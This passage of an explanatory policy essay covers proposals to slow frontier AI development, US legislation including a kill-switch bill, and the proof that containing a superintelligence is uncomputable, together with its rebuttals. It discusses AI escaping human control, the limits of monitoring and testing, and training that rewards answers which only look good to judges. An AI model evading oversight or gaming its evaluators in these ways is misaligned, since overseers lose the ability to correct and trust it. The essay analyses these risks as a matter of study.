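The waiting period would matter most in a runaway loop. If each generation of models takes six months to develop, a 75-day wait slows progress by less than a third. If AI cut development to a week, a wait of 60 to 90 days would still limit the company to about four to six generations a year. But each generation could still be a large step. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI objects that the plan would not stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is today.

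Anthropic has taken some of these steps without waiting for a law. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model for research on its successor. These steps show that a company can slow down a little on its own, but they are too small to show that it would give up its lead.

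Amodei opposes a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he thinks companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that careful management can make the risk acceptable and complains that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have done none of what Amodei now proposes. He suggests writing a strong bill based on Amodei's essay and seeing whether Anthropic backs it.

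Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its own regulators. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed cost of audits, but firms that make many small custom models can't. Townhall cites the board that once regulated American airlines and never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. Sacks also disputes that METR is independent, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, though METR's finding that Anthropic might already have crossed a warning threshold was unfavorable to the company.

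Sacks would rely more on product liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause. Liability costs careful firms little, but it applies after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. The regulatory capture argument is a good reason to exempt small developers and choose evaluators carefully. But the danger could still be real, since a rule can protect both the public and Anthropic's profits.

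Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. A summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) defines superintelligence partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance". That would also cover AGI, and a court might struggle to decide which existing models qualify. Two narrower bills have sponsors from both parties. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a way to shut their systems down.

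Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks that could revive stalled legislation. Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. In September Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. According to Reuters, he told reporters in November "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported later that month that he still opposed "any form of robust regulation".

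People who think American restraint would be pointless usually cite China. Sacks considers China very unlikely to join a global agreement. But the Chinese government has no more reason than the American one to want a machine that escapes its control, and in November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. An essay doesn't commit a government to anything, and China may also hope to catch up while its rivals hesitate. Grace points out that if fear of China is all that keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose a joint slowdown and expect the Americans to agree. Neither government has yet made the other a detailed offer that includes inspections.

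### The proof that containment is uncomputable

People sometimes support the second half of premise 4 with a mathematical proof. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no program can reliably decide whether a superintelligence will harm people. The argument relies on Turing's proof that no program can always predict whether another program will halt.

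Suppose a perfect harm checker could examine any program and its input and always determine correctly whether running it would hurt people. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program would be harmful exactly when T halts, so the checker's answer would reveal whether T halts. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

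To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Their strict definition of containment requires the controller to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an overcautious controller. One that runs only programs proved safe would refuse many harmless ones, but it would never run a harmful one, provided the proofs cover everything that matters.

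In a related reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge argues that people need to check only the programs they intend to run, not every possible program, and that engineers can write those programs to be easier to check. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers have also proved that particular operating systems work as specified.

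Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this, arguing that a machine restricted enough to verify would be unable to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. CSER answers that even a very capable AI would not have to run arbitrary programs. That is possible, but today's agents routinely write and run new programs, and much of their value comes from doing so. Their developers could limit how long those programs run and what they can access, though this would make the agents somewhat less useful.

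A problem that Alfonseca and colleagues described as open in 2021 has since been solved. It concerns the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that runs for the most steps before halting. No general method can identify it for every size, and in the five-state case about 40 programs had not yet been proved to run forever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled that case with a computer-checked proof covering 181,385,789 programs. The longest-running one that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. A problem with no general solution can therefore still be solved in a particular case. But these programs are tiny, and the six-state record was already above 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, so their warning about much larger systems is still relevant.

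In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), the physicist Matthew Fox also disputes some of the mathematics. Fox finds that Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, does not in general prove that it is impossible to decide whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral, though for some traits it may be impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that a practical checker's error rate might be as small as anyone likes, though not zero. People accept such risks with other software, but errors would be more dangerous with a superintelligence. If a checker wrongly passed one harmful action in a million, and the machine attempted a billion harmful actions, about a thousand would get through, and even one might cause a disaster.

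A more immediate obstacle is that nobody can define harm precisely. Engineers can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory because they can state that condition exactly. To prove that an AI never manipulates a voter, they would need a mathematical definition of manipulation and would then have to apply it to a model whose behaviour comes from a trillion learned numbers.

### What present methods can and can't do

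Without proofs, developers rely on training, testing and monitoring. These methods work well enough for more than a billion people to use AI. But training rewards answers that look good to the people or models judging them, and those answers may not actually be good. This becomes harder to notice as the work exceeds the judges' understanding. Researchers also understand only part of what happens inside a model.

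Testing also cannot rule out rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over a billion uses, that rate would produce about 300,000 failures. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful for a model with abilities that no earlier model had.

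In September Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. The physicist Max Tegmark told CBS News that the chance of losing control within a few decades is "way above 50%" if there is an unrestrained race to build billions of superintelligent robots. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that today's systems are nowhere near humans in general ability. If she is right, researchers have more time to make the needed improvements in alignment and monitoring.

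Nobody currently knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligence. That is a strong reason not to build one yet, though it doesn't show that control is impossible. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further in their own memo of 30 November, warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. If one company couldn't, it and its rivals would all have to stop, which again requires an agreement that somebody can verify and enforce.
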